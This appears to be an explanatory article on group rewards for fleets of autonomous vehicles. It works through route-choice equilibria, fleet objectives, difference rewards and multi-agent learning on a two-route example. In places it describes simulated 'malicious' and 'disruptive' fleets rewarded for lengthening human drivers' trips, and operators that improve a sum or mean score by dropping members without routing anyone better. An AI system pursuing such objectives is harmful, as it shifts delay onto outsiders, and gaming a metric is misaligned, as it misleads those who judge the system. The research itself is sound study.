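# Group rewards for coalitions of autonomous agents: summing members' costs, and what this does to outsiders

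## Agents, costs and a two-route road network

A group reward gives several autonomous agents a shared objective, which is to keep the sum of their costs low. Usually, each agent minimises only its own cost. Much of the research concerns autonomous vehicles (AVs) that one operator routes as a fleet on roads shared with human drivers. The operator can send each car along whichever route is fastest for that car, or it can send some cars on a longer route because this saves the rest of the fleet more time than those cars lose. How does minimising the fleet's total travel time in this way affect everyone else on the road?

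*Social impact of CAVs* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2024) simulated fleets of connected and autonomous vehicles (CAVs) and found that outsiders can gain or lose, depending on the fleet's size and goal. The explanation requires some terms from game theory and a road network small enough to solve with a quadratic equation.

### Agents, rewards and coalitions

An agent is anything that makes a choice, such as a human driver, a self-driving car, or an operator who chooses for hundreds of cars at once. An action is one of the agent's options, which in route choice is a route picked before departure. The cost of an action is whatever the agent wants less of, here minutes of travel. The reward is the negative of the cost, so a 20-minute trip has a reward of −20.

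The reward assigned to a human driver is a guess about what people want, whereas the designer of an AV chooses its reward. *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for routing algorithms, lets the designer build that reward from any weighted mix of the travel times of the vehicle, its group and the whole system.

The choice of reward matters because cars slow each other down. This delay is an externality, a cost or benefit that one agent's decision brings to others who had no say in it. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a driver who picks a congested freeway over an empty back road. The driver saves a minute or two but adds perhaps a few seconds to the trip of each person behind. Over a long queue, those seconds can add up to far more than the driver saved.

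A coalition is a set of agents that choose their actions to serve a shared objective. Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky (2011), in *Equilibrium and Potential in Coalitional Congestion Games*, give the example of truck drivers who work for the same shipping company. A fleet of AVs under one operator is also a coalition. Its fleet share is the fraction of vehicles on the road that belong to it. An outsider is an agent that uses the same roads but whose cost is not included in the coalition's sum. Outsiders in this literature are usually human drivers, but a rival company's cars would also qualify.

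Researchers use the word "selfish" in different ways. In the simulation framework described in *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), a selfish AV minimises its own delay, and a "collaborative" AV also counts its group's delay. Jamróz and colleagues use "selfish" for a fleet that minimises its collective travel time, which is close to collaborative behaviour in *RouteRL*. Safer terms are "individual objective" (each vehicle minimises its own cost) and "fleet objective" (the fleet minimises the total cost of its own vehicles).

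A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, such that no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. It may not be good for the agents as a group. In an example from Boyles and colleagues, two arrested thieves each get one year less in jail by testifying, whatever the other does. Both therefore testify and serve 14 years each, though they would have served only one year each if both had stayed silent. Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky note that once coalitions form in a congestion game, there is typically no longer an equilibrium in which every player settles on one definite action.

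In reinforcement learning, an agent finds good actions by trial and error. It acts, receives a reward, and shifts towards the actions that have led to higher rewards. In route choice, each trial is one day's commute. The vehicles pick routes, a traffic simulator calculates how long each trip took, and those times become the vehicles' rewards.

### The network

Jamróz and colleagues picture a city with a river and two ways across. Route A is short but has little capacity. Route B is longer and has more. On a given morning 1,000 drivers must cross, and the time each route takes depends only on q, the number of vehicles that chose it:

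- Route A: 5 (1 + (q/500)²) minutes
- Route B: 15 (1 + (q/800)²) minutes

Route A takes 5 minutes when empty, and route B takes 15. The capacities are 500 and 800, and a route at capacity takes twice as long as an empty one. The journal *Scientific Reports* later published the study as *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (2025).

These formulas are Bureau of Public Roads functions, which transport planners have used for decades. The version Boyles and colleagues give as common raises travel time by 15% at capacity and uses a fourth power where Jamróz and colleagues use a square. Traffic on this network therefore slows at much lower volumes than in a standard planning model. The formulas also leave out traffic lights, accidents and the order in which cars arrive, and Jamróz and colleagues call them a coarse approximation. The exact travel times deserve little weight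 as a forecast for any real city, but the network is useful because anyone can check what happens on it.

### What drivers do when each looks after itself

Suppose every driver knows both travel times and wants the shorter trip. If all 1,000 drivers took route A, the trip would take 25 minutes, compared with 15 on the empty route B. If they all took route B, it would take over 38 minutes, compared with 5 on the empty route A. So drivers keep switching to the faster route until they are spread over both and the two times are equal.

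Transport engineers call this resting point the user equilibrium: a state in which no driver can shorten the trip by changing route alone. It is the Nash equilibrium of the route-choice game. To find it, set the two travel times equal, with q vehicles on A and 1,000 − q on B:

5 (1 + (q/500)²) = 15 (1 + ((1,000 − q)/800)²)

The solution is about 755 vehicles on route A and 245 on route B, and every trip takes about 16.4 minutes. These figures are calculated from the published formulas, not taken from the paper's simulations. With whole numbers of drivers, nobody can save time by switching routes. Moving from A to B lengthens a driver's trip from 16.40 to 16.42 minutes, and moving from B to A lengthens it from 16.41 to 16.43.

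Real drivers don't have perfect knowledge, and they don't all care only about travel time. Boyles and colleagues defend the assumption for commuters, who make the same trip every day and learn what to expect, but reject it for cases such as holiday traffic around a national park. Jamróz and colleagues drop it altogether in their simulations and give human drivers personal tastes and imperfect estimates. The user equilibrium is therefore a reference point, and a fleet's effect on human drivers can depend on how close to it they were to begin with.

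### What a planner would do

The system optimum is the assignment of vehicles to routes with the lowest total travel time. A planner who looks for it has to count the externality. One more vehicle on a route brings its own travel time, and it also slows every vehicle already there. That second part is the vehicle's marginal cost: the extra travel time its presence imposes on others. (Boyles and colleagues give the name to the sum of the two parts. From here on it means only the delay to others.)

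In symbols, if t(q) is the travel time with q vehicles on the route and t′(q) is the amount by which one more vehicle raises it, the marginal cost is q × t′(q). On this network that comes to 10 (q/500)² minutes on route A and 30 (q/800)² minutes on route B. The total is lowest when own time plus marginal cost is the same on both routes, since otherwise the planner could save time by moving a vehicle from the dearer route to the cheaper one:

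5 + 15 (q/500)² = 15 + 45 ((1,000 − q)/800)²

This gives about 597 vehicles on A and 403 on B. These numbers again come from rechecked arithmetic, and they agree with the one figure Jamróz and colleagues state, a fraction of roughly 0.6 on route A at the system optimum.

| | User equilibrium | System optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles on A / B | 755 / 245 | 597 / 403 |
| Minutes on A / B | 16.4 / 16.4 | 12.1 / 18.8 |
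| Mean travel time (minutes) | 16.4 | 14.8 |
| Marginal cost on A / B (minutes) | 22.8 / 2.8 | 14.3 / 7.6 |
| Own time plus marginal cost on A / B | 39.2 / 19.2 | 26.4 / 26.4 |

The left-hand column shows what goes wrong when each driver decides alone. Both routes take 16.4 minutes, so they look equally good to a driver. But a car on route A adds 22.8 minutes to the others' total travel time, while a car on route B adds 2.8. A driver who moved from A to B would lose about one second and save everybody else about 20 minutes in total. No driver with an individual objective will make the move, because it would lengthen their own trip.

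### Why somebody has to take the slower route

On this network, no split of drivers gives both the lower total and equal times. The two routes are equally fast only at the user equilibrium, where each trip takes 16.4 minutes. Because the number of drivers is fixed, every car that leaves A moves to B, so the trip over B gets longer whenever the trip over A gets shorter.

At the system optimum, the 597 drivers on route A each save about 4.3 minutes compared with the user equilibrium, or roughly 2,550 minutes in all. The 403 drivers on route B, of whom 245 were already there and 158 switched from A, each lose about 2.4 minutes, or roughly 970 in all. The net saving is about 1,580 minutes, or 26 hours of driving in a single morning.

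Drivers on B also have an incentive to defect, because a driver who switches to A cuts the trip from 18.8 minutes to 12.2. The switch saves that driver 6.7 minutes and adds almost exactly as much to everyone else's combined travel time, as one should expect at the point where the total is lowest. The driver feels only the gain, so the system optimum is not a Nash equilibrium. It holds only if something keeps drivers on route B, such as an operator's orders, a toll, or a promise of better treatment tomorrow.

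*Average Unfairness in Routing Games* (Su, Alanqary and colleagues, 2026) compares three measures of unfairness. At this network's system optimum, the slowest route in use takes 1.55 times as long as the fastest, the average trip takes 1.22 times as long as the fastest, and the slowest route takes 1.15 times as long as everyone's trip at the user equilibrium. The paper proves that all three ratios have the same ceiling at a system optimum, which depends on how steeply travel times rise with traffic. When times rise with the square of traffic, as they do here, the ceiling is 3, so this network is a fairly mild case. The 1.15 ratio matters to a driver deciding whether to join a centrally routed system, while the 1.55 ratio matters to one who has already joined and been assigned route B for the day.

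Drivers can reduce the unfairness by taking turns. In *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair*, Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025) start from three drivers who each need 5 minutes when they don't coordinate. Coordination could change the trips to 3, 3 and 6 minutes, which lowers the total from 15 minutes to 12 but leaves one driver worse off. If the three rotate, each gets two fast days and one slow one and averages 4 minutes. On the river network, rotation would put every driver on route B about two days in five, for an average of 14.8 minutes. Completing a cycle can take a long time. In their Barcelona simulation, the median cycle lasted 11 days, but 5% lasted more than 90. Hoffmann and colleagues accept that a driver could still gain by deviating on a given day, and they mention expulsion from the scheme as one possible penalty. They expect that most people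 would comply, though, because they save time over the whole cycle.

### How much there is to gain

The price of anarchy is the ratio of total travel time at user equilibrium to total travel time at system optimum. Here it is about 1.11, so drivers who choose their own routes spend about 11% more time on the road than they need to. Boyles and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.63 for any network whose travel times follow quadratic formulas. The ratio in real cities seems to be far lower. Boyles and colleagues cite studies of Istanbul and Chicago and put the typical difference at a few percent, while Hoffmann and colleagues cite an estimate of up to 30% for some modern networks.

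That gap limits what all drivers together can gain from better routing, but not what a fleet can gain for itself, because a fleet can also gain at the expense of outsiders. Suppose that, in the user equilibrium, 100 of the 755 vehicles on route A belong to one operator. Each car on A slows every other car there by about 1.8 seconds, which adds up to the 22.8 minutes of marginal cost. A lone driver ignores all of this delay, while a planner who routes everybody counts all of it. An operator with a fleet objective counts only the delay to the other 99 fleet cars, about 3 minutes. The operator's sum leaves out the remaining 19.8 minutes, which outsiders lose when a fleet car joins route A and save when one leaves.

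## Writing a group reward as a sum of members' costs

The fleet objective takes one line to write down. If S is the coalition and cᵢ is the cost that member i bears, the group reward is

R_S = −Σ cᵢ, adding up over every member i of S

Three cars whose trips take 10, 12 and 20 minutes have a group reward of −42. Maximising this reward is the same as minimising their total travel time.

The formula gives the individual objective when S contains a single agent and the planner's objective when S contains everybody on the road. *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games* (Wan, 2012) treats both as limiting cases of one model, in which traffic settles at the user equilibrium with no coalitions and at the system optimum with one coalition of everyone. A fleet falls between these cases, and how close it is to each depends on how many of the vehicles it slows down are its own.

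### What an operator compares

Let f be the number of fleet cars on a route and q the number of all vehicles on it. As before, t is the travel time and t′ is the extra delay that one more vehicle causes to each vehicle on the route. The fleet's total travel time over the two routes is

f_A × t_A + f_B × t_B

Adding one more fleet car to route A raises the fleet's total travel time by t_A + f_A t_A′. The first term is the added car's own trip, and the second is the delay of t_A′ to each of the f_A fleet cars already there. The product rule gives the same result. The added car also delays outsiders on the route by a total of (q_A − f_A) t_A′, but the fleet's total does not include this delay.

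At the operator's best split, t + f t′ is the same on every route it uses and at least as high on any other route. Otherwise, the operator could lower the total by moving a car from a route with a higher value to one with a lower value. In *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency*, Toso, Parise and colleagues (2024) use this condition alongside the ordinary one for independent drivers: each independent driver takes a route with the lowest t, and each fleet car takes a route with the lowest t + f t′. Meeting the fleet condition guarantees the lowest total only if the fleet's total has a single low point, as it does on the river network, where each extra vehicle on a route adds more delay than the one before.

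Suppose again that the network is at its user equilibrium and that a fleet has 100 cars, all of them on route A.

| Who decides | Compares | Route A (minutes) | Route B (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An individual | t | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| The fleet's operator | t + f t′ | 19.4 | 16.4 |
| A planner for everyone | t + q t′ | 39.2 | 19.2 |

An individual gains nothing by leaving route A, but the operator moves a car to B because this saves its other 99 cars 3.0 minutes. The operator ignores both the much larger saving for the human drivers on A and the 2.8 minutes that the 245 on B lose.

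The derivative t′ is an approximation, because cars come in whole numbers. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, avoid this approximation by rerunning the traffic simulation without the car and adding up the changes in everyone else's trip time. Doing this calculation by hand for a car on route A gives a marginal cost of 22.76 minutes, compared with 22.80 from the derivative, so the approximation makes little difference on this network.

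How many cars would the operator move? Suppose the 900 human drivers keep to their routes for the day. Jamróz and colleagues give their simulated operator this kind of problem every morning: it knows how many humans will take each route and then picks its own split. Solving the condition puts 66 fleet cars on A and 34 on B. Their average trip falls from 16.40 minutes to 15.88, which saves the fleet 52 minutes in all. A planner in charge of the same 100 cars would send every one of them over B. (These are again calculations from the published travel-time formulas. What the human drivers do on later days can change the picture a good deal.)

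The fleet stops at 34 because each car it moves lowers f on A and raises it on B. For the same reason, larger fleets use slow roads more. *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games* (Wan, 2015) gives an example in which two companies each control half the traffic between two points. The first road costs t + 10 per unit of traffic and the second costs 10t + 1, where t is now the share of all traffic on that road. At equilibrium, each company sends 36% of its traffic over the first road, although it costs more per unit than the second.

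Then the first company splits itself into two independent halves, each minimising its own total. Each half sends only 9% of its traffic over the dear road. The rival responds by sending 50% of its own traffic there, up from 36%. Added together, the two halves now pay 4.12, where the undivided company paid 4.23, and the rival's cost rises from 4.23 to 4.59. (These figures come from solving the example's equations again. Wan prints 4.14 in place of 4.23, which leaves the direction of the result unchanged.)

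The company instructed its traffic to minimise its total cost, but that total was lower when the company told two managers to ignore each other. Maximising R_S gives the coalition its best reply to what the agents outside it are doing. If those agents adjust, a different instruction can leave the coalition with a lower total.

### Sum or mean

A coalition's mean cost is its total cost divided by the number of members. While membership stays fixed, the same action minimises both. Toso and colleagues describe their fleet as minimising its average travel time but write its cost function as a total. This is fine because the size of the fleet is given.

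A group reward based on the sum or mean of members' costs becomes misleading when membership changes. Suppose three cars in a coalition have trips of 10, 12 and 20 minutes, a sum of 42 and a mean of 14. If the third car leaves the coalition, the sum falls to 22 and the mean to 11. Both measures improve, but nobody travels any faster, because the third driver still needs 20 minutes and is no longer counted.

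The sum and the mean can also move in opposite directions. Dropping the 10-minute car lowers the sum to 32 but raises the mean to 16. Admitting a fourth car with a 13-minute trip raises the sum to 55 but lowers the mean to 13.75. An operator judged by either measure can therefore improve its score without routing anyone better. It can lower the sum by removing any car, and the sum is lowest with no cars at all. It can lower the mean by dropping customers with long trips and recruiting customers with short ones.

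The solution is to follow the same people before and after, whether or not they are still in the fleet. Jamróz and colleagues do this for perceived travel time, a statistic that adds each driver's personal like or dislike of a route to the minutes spent on it. Their "before" figure covers only the drivers who will still be driving themselves after the fleet arrives. The published version, *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, adds an experiment in which people can switch in and out of the fleet. The researchers leave perceived time out of that experiment because, they say, it has no straightforward interpretation when someone may switch several times.

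Using means causes a second problem when an objective combines two groups of different sizes. Suppose a designer wants AVs to care equally about AVs and humans, and gives each group's mean travel time a weight of one half. With 100 AVs and 900 humans, a minute on one AV's trip changes the objective by 1/200, while a minute on one human's trip changes it by 1/1,800, so each AV counts nine times as much as each human. Under this objective, the AVs would accept a plan that saves every AV one minute and delays every human by half a minute, although it adds 350 minutes to total travel time. To treat people equally, the designer has to weight each mean by its group's share of the population, here 0.1 and 0.9, which is equivalent to using the sum.

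When a reward puts weights on group totals, the trade-off between average trips depends on the size of each group. One of the fleets in Jamróz and colleagues, which they call disruptive, minimises its own total travel time minus nine times the humans' total. With 100 fleet cars and 900 humans, the operator would accept an extra 81 minutes on its average trip to add one minute to the average human trip. With 900 fleet cars and 100 humans, it would accept only one minute. The researchers describe this fleet as harming humans at a bounded cost to itself, but the formula sets no upper limit on that cost, only an exchange rate of nine total fleet minutes for one total human minute.

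### What drops out of the total

A total does not show how much each member contributes to it. In the 66/34 split, the 66 cars on route A each gain a minute compared with the user equilibrium, and the 34 on route B each lose 25 seconds. The operator gains 52 minutes overall and has no reason to care which cars are the 34. Toso and colleagues expect navigation and ride-hailing companies to disadvantage some users in this way to lower average travel times and keep their customers.

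How much a member minds losing depends on whether the same member always loses. Jamróz and colleagues have the operator decide how many cars take each route, then draw the cars at random. If the operator repeated the draw every day on the river network, each car would take route B about one day in three and average 15.88 minutes, half a minute less than without the fleet. The operator could instead give route B to the same 34 customers every day, and its group reward would be the same.

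The same researchers report a separate measure of inequality, the standard deviation of all drivers' travel times, which they call the equity gap. On the river network it is close to zero at the user equilibrium and about 3.3 minutes at the system optimum.

Adding up minutes also assumes that a minute is worth the same to every member, so a minute's delay counts equally for a passenger late for work and a van full of furniture. *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* mentions vehicles carrying non-perishable goods as a fleet whose own travel time might hardly matter. The designer can account for such differences with a weighted sum, −Σ wᵢcᵢ, where wᵢ is the value of a minute to member i.

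Weighting members' costs can change how many cars take each route, as well as which cars take it. Suppose that 50 of the 100 fleet cars carry passengers and 50 carry parcels, and that a minute of a passenger car's time counts three times as much as a minute of a parcel car's. With the human drivers' routes again held fixed, the weighted sum is lowest when all the passenger cars take route A and all the parcel cars take route B, which puts 16 more cars on B than the plain sum did. The fleet's total travel time rises by about 11 minutes, but the passengers' trips drop to 14.9 minutes. Choosing the weights is hard because members have reason to exaggerate how busy they are.

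There are other ways to combine the members' costs. An operator could minimise the cost of the worst-off member, or it could require every member to gain compared with some starting point. Say the three members with trips of 10, 12 and 20 minutes can choose between three plans:

- Trips of 5, 11 and 22 minutes. The total drops to 38, the lowest of the three, but the slowest member gets slower.
- Trips of 14, 14 and 15 minutes. The total rises to 43, but the worst trip is now only 15 minutes.
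- Trips of 9, 11 and 19.5 minutes. The total is 39.5, and everybody gains something.

An operator who minimises the sum picks the first plan. One who minimises the worst trip picks the second, even though it makes two of the three members slower. If every member has to gain, only the third plan qualifies.

On the river network, an operator who minimises the worst trip would keep all 100 cars on route A, and so would one who insists that every member gain on the day. The worst trip with every car on A is 16.40 minutes, and the first car to try route B would need 16.42. Keeping that car on A spares it a delay of about one second but gives up a saving of three minutes for the rest of the fleet. Because no car ever switches, the fleet loses the whole 52-minute saving.

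That is a lot to give up to protect members who could instead take turns. If each member's gain is judged over a month of random draws, the 66/34 split meets the requirement that everyone gain, and the conflict between that requirement and the sum largely disappears. The conflict remains when members use the service only once or can leave after a bad day, which is why theories of voluntary coalitions usually start from what each member gains.

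### One name, several objectives

Two groups of experiments from the same laboratory use weighted objectives of this kind and call them by several of the same names. In Jamróz and colleagues' model, a single operator chooses how many fleet cars to send over route A, and puts one weight on the fleet's total travel time and another on the humans' total.

*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulates 1,200 drivers in the Hungarian town of Csömör and replaces 377 of them with AVs. There is no operator, and each AV learns for itself. Each AV's objective combines its own travel time with the mean travel times of its own group, the other group, and all traffic. The means cover only traffic within five minutes of the AV's departure.

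In both papers the vehicles minimise the weighted result, so a positive weight means "keep this time short" and a negative weight means "make this time long". (Akman and colleagues call the result a reward even though their AVs minimise it, which reverses the usual sign.)

| What the vehicles aim for | Jamróz and colleagues: weights on fleet total, human total | Akman and colleagues: weights on own time, group mean, other group's mean, mean of all |
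|---|---|---|
| Own trip short | none | Selfish: 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Own trip and group's trips short | none | Collaborative: 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Fleet's trips short | Selfish: 1, 0 | none |
| Own trip and everyone's trips short | none | Social: 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 |
| Everyone's trips short | Social: 1, 1 | Altruistic: 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Humans' trips short | Altruistic: 0, 1 | none |
| Humans' trips long | Malicious: 0, −1 | Malicious: 0, 0, −1, 0 |
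| Own or fleet's trips short, humans' trips long | Disruptive: 1, −9 | Competitive: 2, 0, −1, 0 |

Psarou and colleagues also use "selfish" for the individual objective, and Akman and colleagues kept all six of that paper's names and meanings in *RouteRL*. "Altruistic" also changes meaning between papers. Akman and colleagues use it for the planner's objective, which Jamróz and colleagues call "social". In Jamróz and colleagues, an altruistic fleet ignores its own travel time and would accept any delay to save the humans a minute. Only "malicious" means nearly the same in both papers.

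In the river network, the cars' routes depend heavily on how "selfish" and "social" are defined. With the 900 humans' routes held fixed, a selfish fleet of 100 cars as Jamróz and colleagues define it puts 34 cars on route B, while 100 selfish AVs as Akman and colleagues define them put none there. The gap is wider for "social". An operator who minimises everyone's total sends all 100 cars over B, but if each AV gives half the weight to its own trip and half to the mean of all 1,000 trips, only one car takes that route.

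This happens because the mean divides the total time by 1,000, so everybody else's time counts for almost nothing next to the AV's own. The first car to switch loses 1.1 seconds and lowers the mean trip by 1.2 seconds, so switching is barely worthwhile. The second would lose 3.6 seconds for a similar drop in the mean, so it stays on A.

The collaborative objective has the same weakness, although it looks closest to a group reward. An AV with equal weights on its own time and its group's mean gives a minute of its own time n + 1 times the weight of another member's minute, where n is the number of AVs in the mean. If the mean covered all 377 AVs in Csömör, the ratio would be 378 to 1. The five-minute window makes n smaller, but the AV's own trip still dominates. On the river network, 100 collaborative AVs would put one car on route B, while 34 would minimise the fleet's total. This is consistent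 with Akman and colleagues' simulations, in which collaborative and selfish AVs ended up with very similar travel times.

Akman and colleagues state that their six behaviours are individual targets and do not add up to a collective objective. A fleet objective would need the weights 0, 1, 0, 0, with the mean taken over the whole fleet, and they did not test this. Their results are evidence about AVs that mostly look after themselves on a shared road. The "selfish" runs of Jamróz and colleagues provide evidence about a fleet that minimises the sum of its members' travel times.

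## How vehicles learn from a group reward

The most direct way to minimise a fleet's total travel time is to let a central operator calculate the best assignment and send each car its route. The "selfish" fleet of Jamróz and colleagues is routed this way. On the river network the calculation is small, because 100 identical cars can split over two routes in only 101 ways. The calculation grows quickly once cars differ in where and when they travel. Ten cars with three routes each have 59,049 combinations, and 111 such cars have about 10⁵³. The operator also has to predict every trip time under each assignment it considers.

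Cars that learn by trial and error don't need the prediction. Every car in the fleet can receive the same reward, the group sum, or each can have its own reward, which includes a term for the group, as the collaborative AVs did in the Csömör simulations.

A central operator and a team of learners with one shared reward both pursue a collective objective in the strict sense. Cars whose individual rewards include a group term generally don't, as the Csömör objectives showed. Individual rewards are still popular because a shared reward is hard to learn from.

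### One car's effect on a fleet's total

The difficulty is working out how much each agent's action contributed to a common result, which is called credit assignment. In the river network, suppose the 900 human drivers keep to their routes, while each of the 100 fleet cars tries route B at random on one morning in ten and otherwise takes A. On a typical morning, a car that takes B instead of A cuts the fleet's total by about 2.1 minutes. But the number of other fleet cars on B varies from day to day, and this alone gives the total a standard deviation of about 6.4 minutes.

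A car that sees only the total would need about 75 mornings on each route before the average difference between them was twice its standard error. If it takes B one morning in ten, 75 mornings on B take two years. These estimates, calculated from the travel-time formulas, are optimistic because they leave out accidents and rain. The other 99 cars are also learning, so a car's results from last spring may no longer apply.

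### The difference reward

The difference reward removes most of that variation. It is the group's result with an agent's action minus the group's result with that agent removed or replaced by a default.

Suppose cars 1 and 2 belong to a fleet and a human drives car 3. A short road takes 6 minutes plus 2 for each vehicle on it, and a long road always takes 13. Cars 2 and 3 are on the short road, and car 1 has to choose between the two roads.

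| | Car 1 on short road | Car 1 on long road | Car 1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1's trip (minutes) | 12 | 13 | none |
| Car 2's trip | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Car 3's trip | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Minus the fleet's total | −24 | −23 | −10 |
| Minus everyone's total | −36 | −33 | −20 |
| Difference reward, members only | −14 | −13 | |
| Difference reward, everyone | −16 | −13 | |

On the short road, car 1's members-only reward is −24 − (−10) = −14. The 14 minutes are car 1's own 12-minute trip plus the 2 minutes it adds to car 2's trip. A reward that counts everyone also includes the 2 minutes car 1 adds to the human's trip, which gives −16.

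With an individual objective, car 1 would take the short road, because it takes 12 minutes and the long road takes 13. With either difference reward, car 1 would take the long road. If the long road took 15 minutes, the two difference rewards would lead to different choices. The members-only reward would be −14 for the short road and −15 for the long road, so car 1 would take the short road. The everyone version would be −16 for the short road and −15 for the long road, so car 1 would still take the long road.

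In symbols, if G is the group reward, a is the list of everybody's actions and a₋ᵢ is the same list without agent i, then agent i's difference reward is

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ)

The second term is the same whichever route car i takes, because the car isn't there. Switching routes therefore changes Dᵢ by exactly as much as it changes G. A car that improves its members-only difference reward improves the fleet's total by the same number of minutes, so this individual reward does serve the collective objective. (The fleet can still get stuck in an assignment that no single car can improve but two cars switching together could.)

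The subtraction cancels any cost that car i doesn't affect. If another fleet car loses 20 minutes behind a broken-down lorry across town, those 20 minutes appear in both terms. On the river network, a fleet car's members-only difference reward averages about −18.8 on route A and −16.7 on route B. The gap is still 2.1 minutes, but the other cars' experiments shift the reward by about 0.2 minutes instead of 6.4, so one morning on each route is usually enough to tell which is better.

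A designer can use a default route instead of removing the car. If car 1's default is the short road, its members-only reward in the example is 0 on the short road and +1 on the long one, the same gap as removing the car gives.

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed the idea around 2000. They called one form of it the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) trace its use in traffic to 2006 work by Tumer and Adrian Agogino and to a 2014 study by Rafael Grunitzki and colleagues, in which drivers learned routes from difference rewards.

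The second term is hard to obtain in practice because nobody can observe the same traffic with one car removed, so the designer needs a simulator or some other estimate. This calculation also keeps all the other vehicles on the routes they took, so it does not account for any human driver who would have switched to the emptier road.

### Value decomposition

The other main remedy keeps the shared reward and lets the learning algorithm divide it up. Each car estimates how much reward each of its actions will bring in the current situation. This estimate is called the action's Q-value. Value Decomposition Networks (VDN) add up the Q-values of the cars' chosen actions and adjust them until the sum matches the group reward. After training, each car takes the action with its highest Q-value. QMIX replaces the sum with a neural network that can combine the Q-values in more complicated ways, but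 raising one car's Q-value must never lower the combined value. Neither method has to simulate a day without one of the cars.

Route choice is difficult for both VDN and QMIX. Suppose that two fleet cars can each take a short road or a long one. The short road takes 5 minutes if one car uses it and 10 minutes each if both do, while the long road always takes 8. The fleet's total is 20 minutes if both take the short road, 16 if both take the long one, and 13 if they split up. If training covers all four combinations equally often, the total averages 16.5 minutes when car 1 takes the short road and 14.5 when it takes the long one. The averages are the same for car 2. VDN would therefore learn to send both cars down the long road, which takes 3 minutes more in total than splitting up. QMIX can't match all four totals either, because the better road for car 1 depends on which road car 2 takes.

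The problem eases if the second car can see what the first one chose, since its Q-values can then depend on that choice. In *RouteRL*, vehicles choose in order of departure, and each AV observes the routes of those that left earlier.

Akman and colleagues used *RouteRL* to compare several algorithms. In a simulation of part of Cologne, 40 of 100 drivers became AVs that shared the malicious reward, which they earned by making human drivers' trips longer. VDN scored highest there. When 20 of 100 drivers in Ingolstadt became AVs with individual objectives, independent Q-learning (IQL), in which each car learns separately, did best. The Cologne result shows that VDN can get AVs to act together, but it doesn't show that VDN would find the routes that save a fleet the most time.

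### Team size and the mix of rewards

Credit assignment is easier in a smaller team, but a smaller team also has less reason to cooperate. This matters in a social dilemma, where each agent gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) studies teams of learning agents in such dilemmas.

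Suppose each of ten agents can give up 1 unit of reward to produce 3 units, which all ten share equally. The contributor gets back only 0.3, so an agent that maximizes only its own reward won't contribute, although each agent would have a net gain of 2 if they all did. In a team of n agents that share the sum of their rewards, one contribution changes the sum by 0.3n − 1, which is negative for three agents and positive for four. With two teams of five, all ten agents would therefore contribute, so they don't need to be on one team. A team of ten has a stronger incentive to contribute, but each agent then has to pick out the effect of its own contribution from ten agents' results instead of five.

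An agent can also learn from a weighted mix of its own reward, its team's and the whole system's, which the same researchers call its "credo" in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022). In the example, paying is worthwhile for a member of a team of five only if it puts more than 58% of its weight on the team's sum and the rest on its own reward. In a team of ten, 26% is enough. A designer who worries about noisy group rewards could use a large team with a modest weight on its sum, or a smaller team with a heavy weight.

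### Standard algorithms on an easy problem

Even individual objectives can be hard to learn when many cars learn at once. Psarou, Akman and colleagues, in *Collaboration Between the City and the Machine Learning Community is Crucial*, tested standard algorithms on a very simple routing problem. Two routes cross, and vehicles on the shorter one must give way to those on the longer one. Everyone does best if all vehicles take the shorter route. Simulated human drivers first learned to do this, then some of them became AVs and started learning for themselves.

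*Optimizing Urban Route Choice for Autonomous Vehicles using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Psarou, 2026), a summary of her doctoral work, lists seven algorithms, including VDN and QMIX, tested on a task where the AVs only had to rediscover what the humans were already doing. Some never found the best solution. Others needed so many simulated days that training would have taken several years of real commuting, with longer trips for humans and AVs in the meantime.

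One likely reason is the give-way sign. An AV that tries the longer route has priority at the crossing and holds up vehicles on the shorter one. So while several AVs are experimenting, the shorter route is slower than it would be if they all stopped experimenting.

The study's title and experiments have changed since its first version in 2025. Psarou describes later experiments that vary the departure times, let human drivers adapt while the AVs train, and add the road network of Ingolstadt. When departure times varied randomly, the AVs failed to converge even on the two-route network after extensive training. They didn't converge in Ingolstadt either, where travel times kept fluctuating. These results are stronger evidence against standard algorithms than the original puzzle was, because real commuters don't leave at the same second every day.

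Training in a simulator would spare real commuters those years of disruption, but Psarou and colleagues point out that there are no accurate models of how humans choose routes. An AV trained against the wrong model would still have to learn on real streets.

### Adding marginal cost to the reward

Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues later tested a different reward at the same crossing. They simulated 22 drivers for 200 days, then replaced 10 of them with AVs and kept the other 12 on the routes they had learned. After each day of AV training, they measured each AV's marginal cost by rerunning the day without that AV.

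The results form a marginal-cost matrix, with a column for each AV removed and a row for each vehicle it might have delayed. In one sample, AV 3 took the shorter route while AVs 1 and 5 took the one with priority. AV 1 delayed AV 3 by 21 seconds, and AV 5 delayed it by another 9.6 seconds despite setting off later.

Each AV's reward combines its own travel time with the total of its column. Psarou and colleagues pass each delay in the column through the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out for large values, before adding them up, so that one extreme delay can't dominate the total. They then multiply the total by a weight, β. Without the flattening and with β equal to 1, the AV's reward would be the difference reward. On the toy network β was 200, so an AV's effect on others counted far more in its reward than its own travel time.

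One version tested counts only delays to other AVs, and another counts delays to everyone. The table gives the range of average travel times across three learning algorithms when traffic had no random variation.

| What each AV's reward includes | AVs' average trip (seconds) | Humans' average trip (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Own time only | 62.0–65.7 | 64.4–70.3 |
| Own time and delay to other AVs | 56.8–57.9 | 50.9–51.9 |
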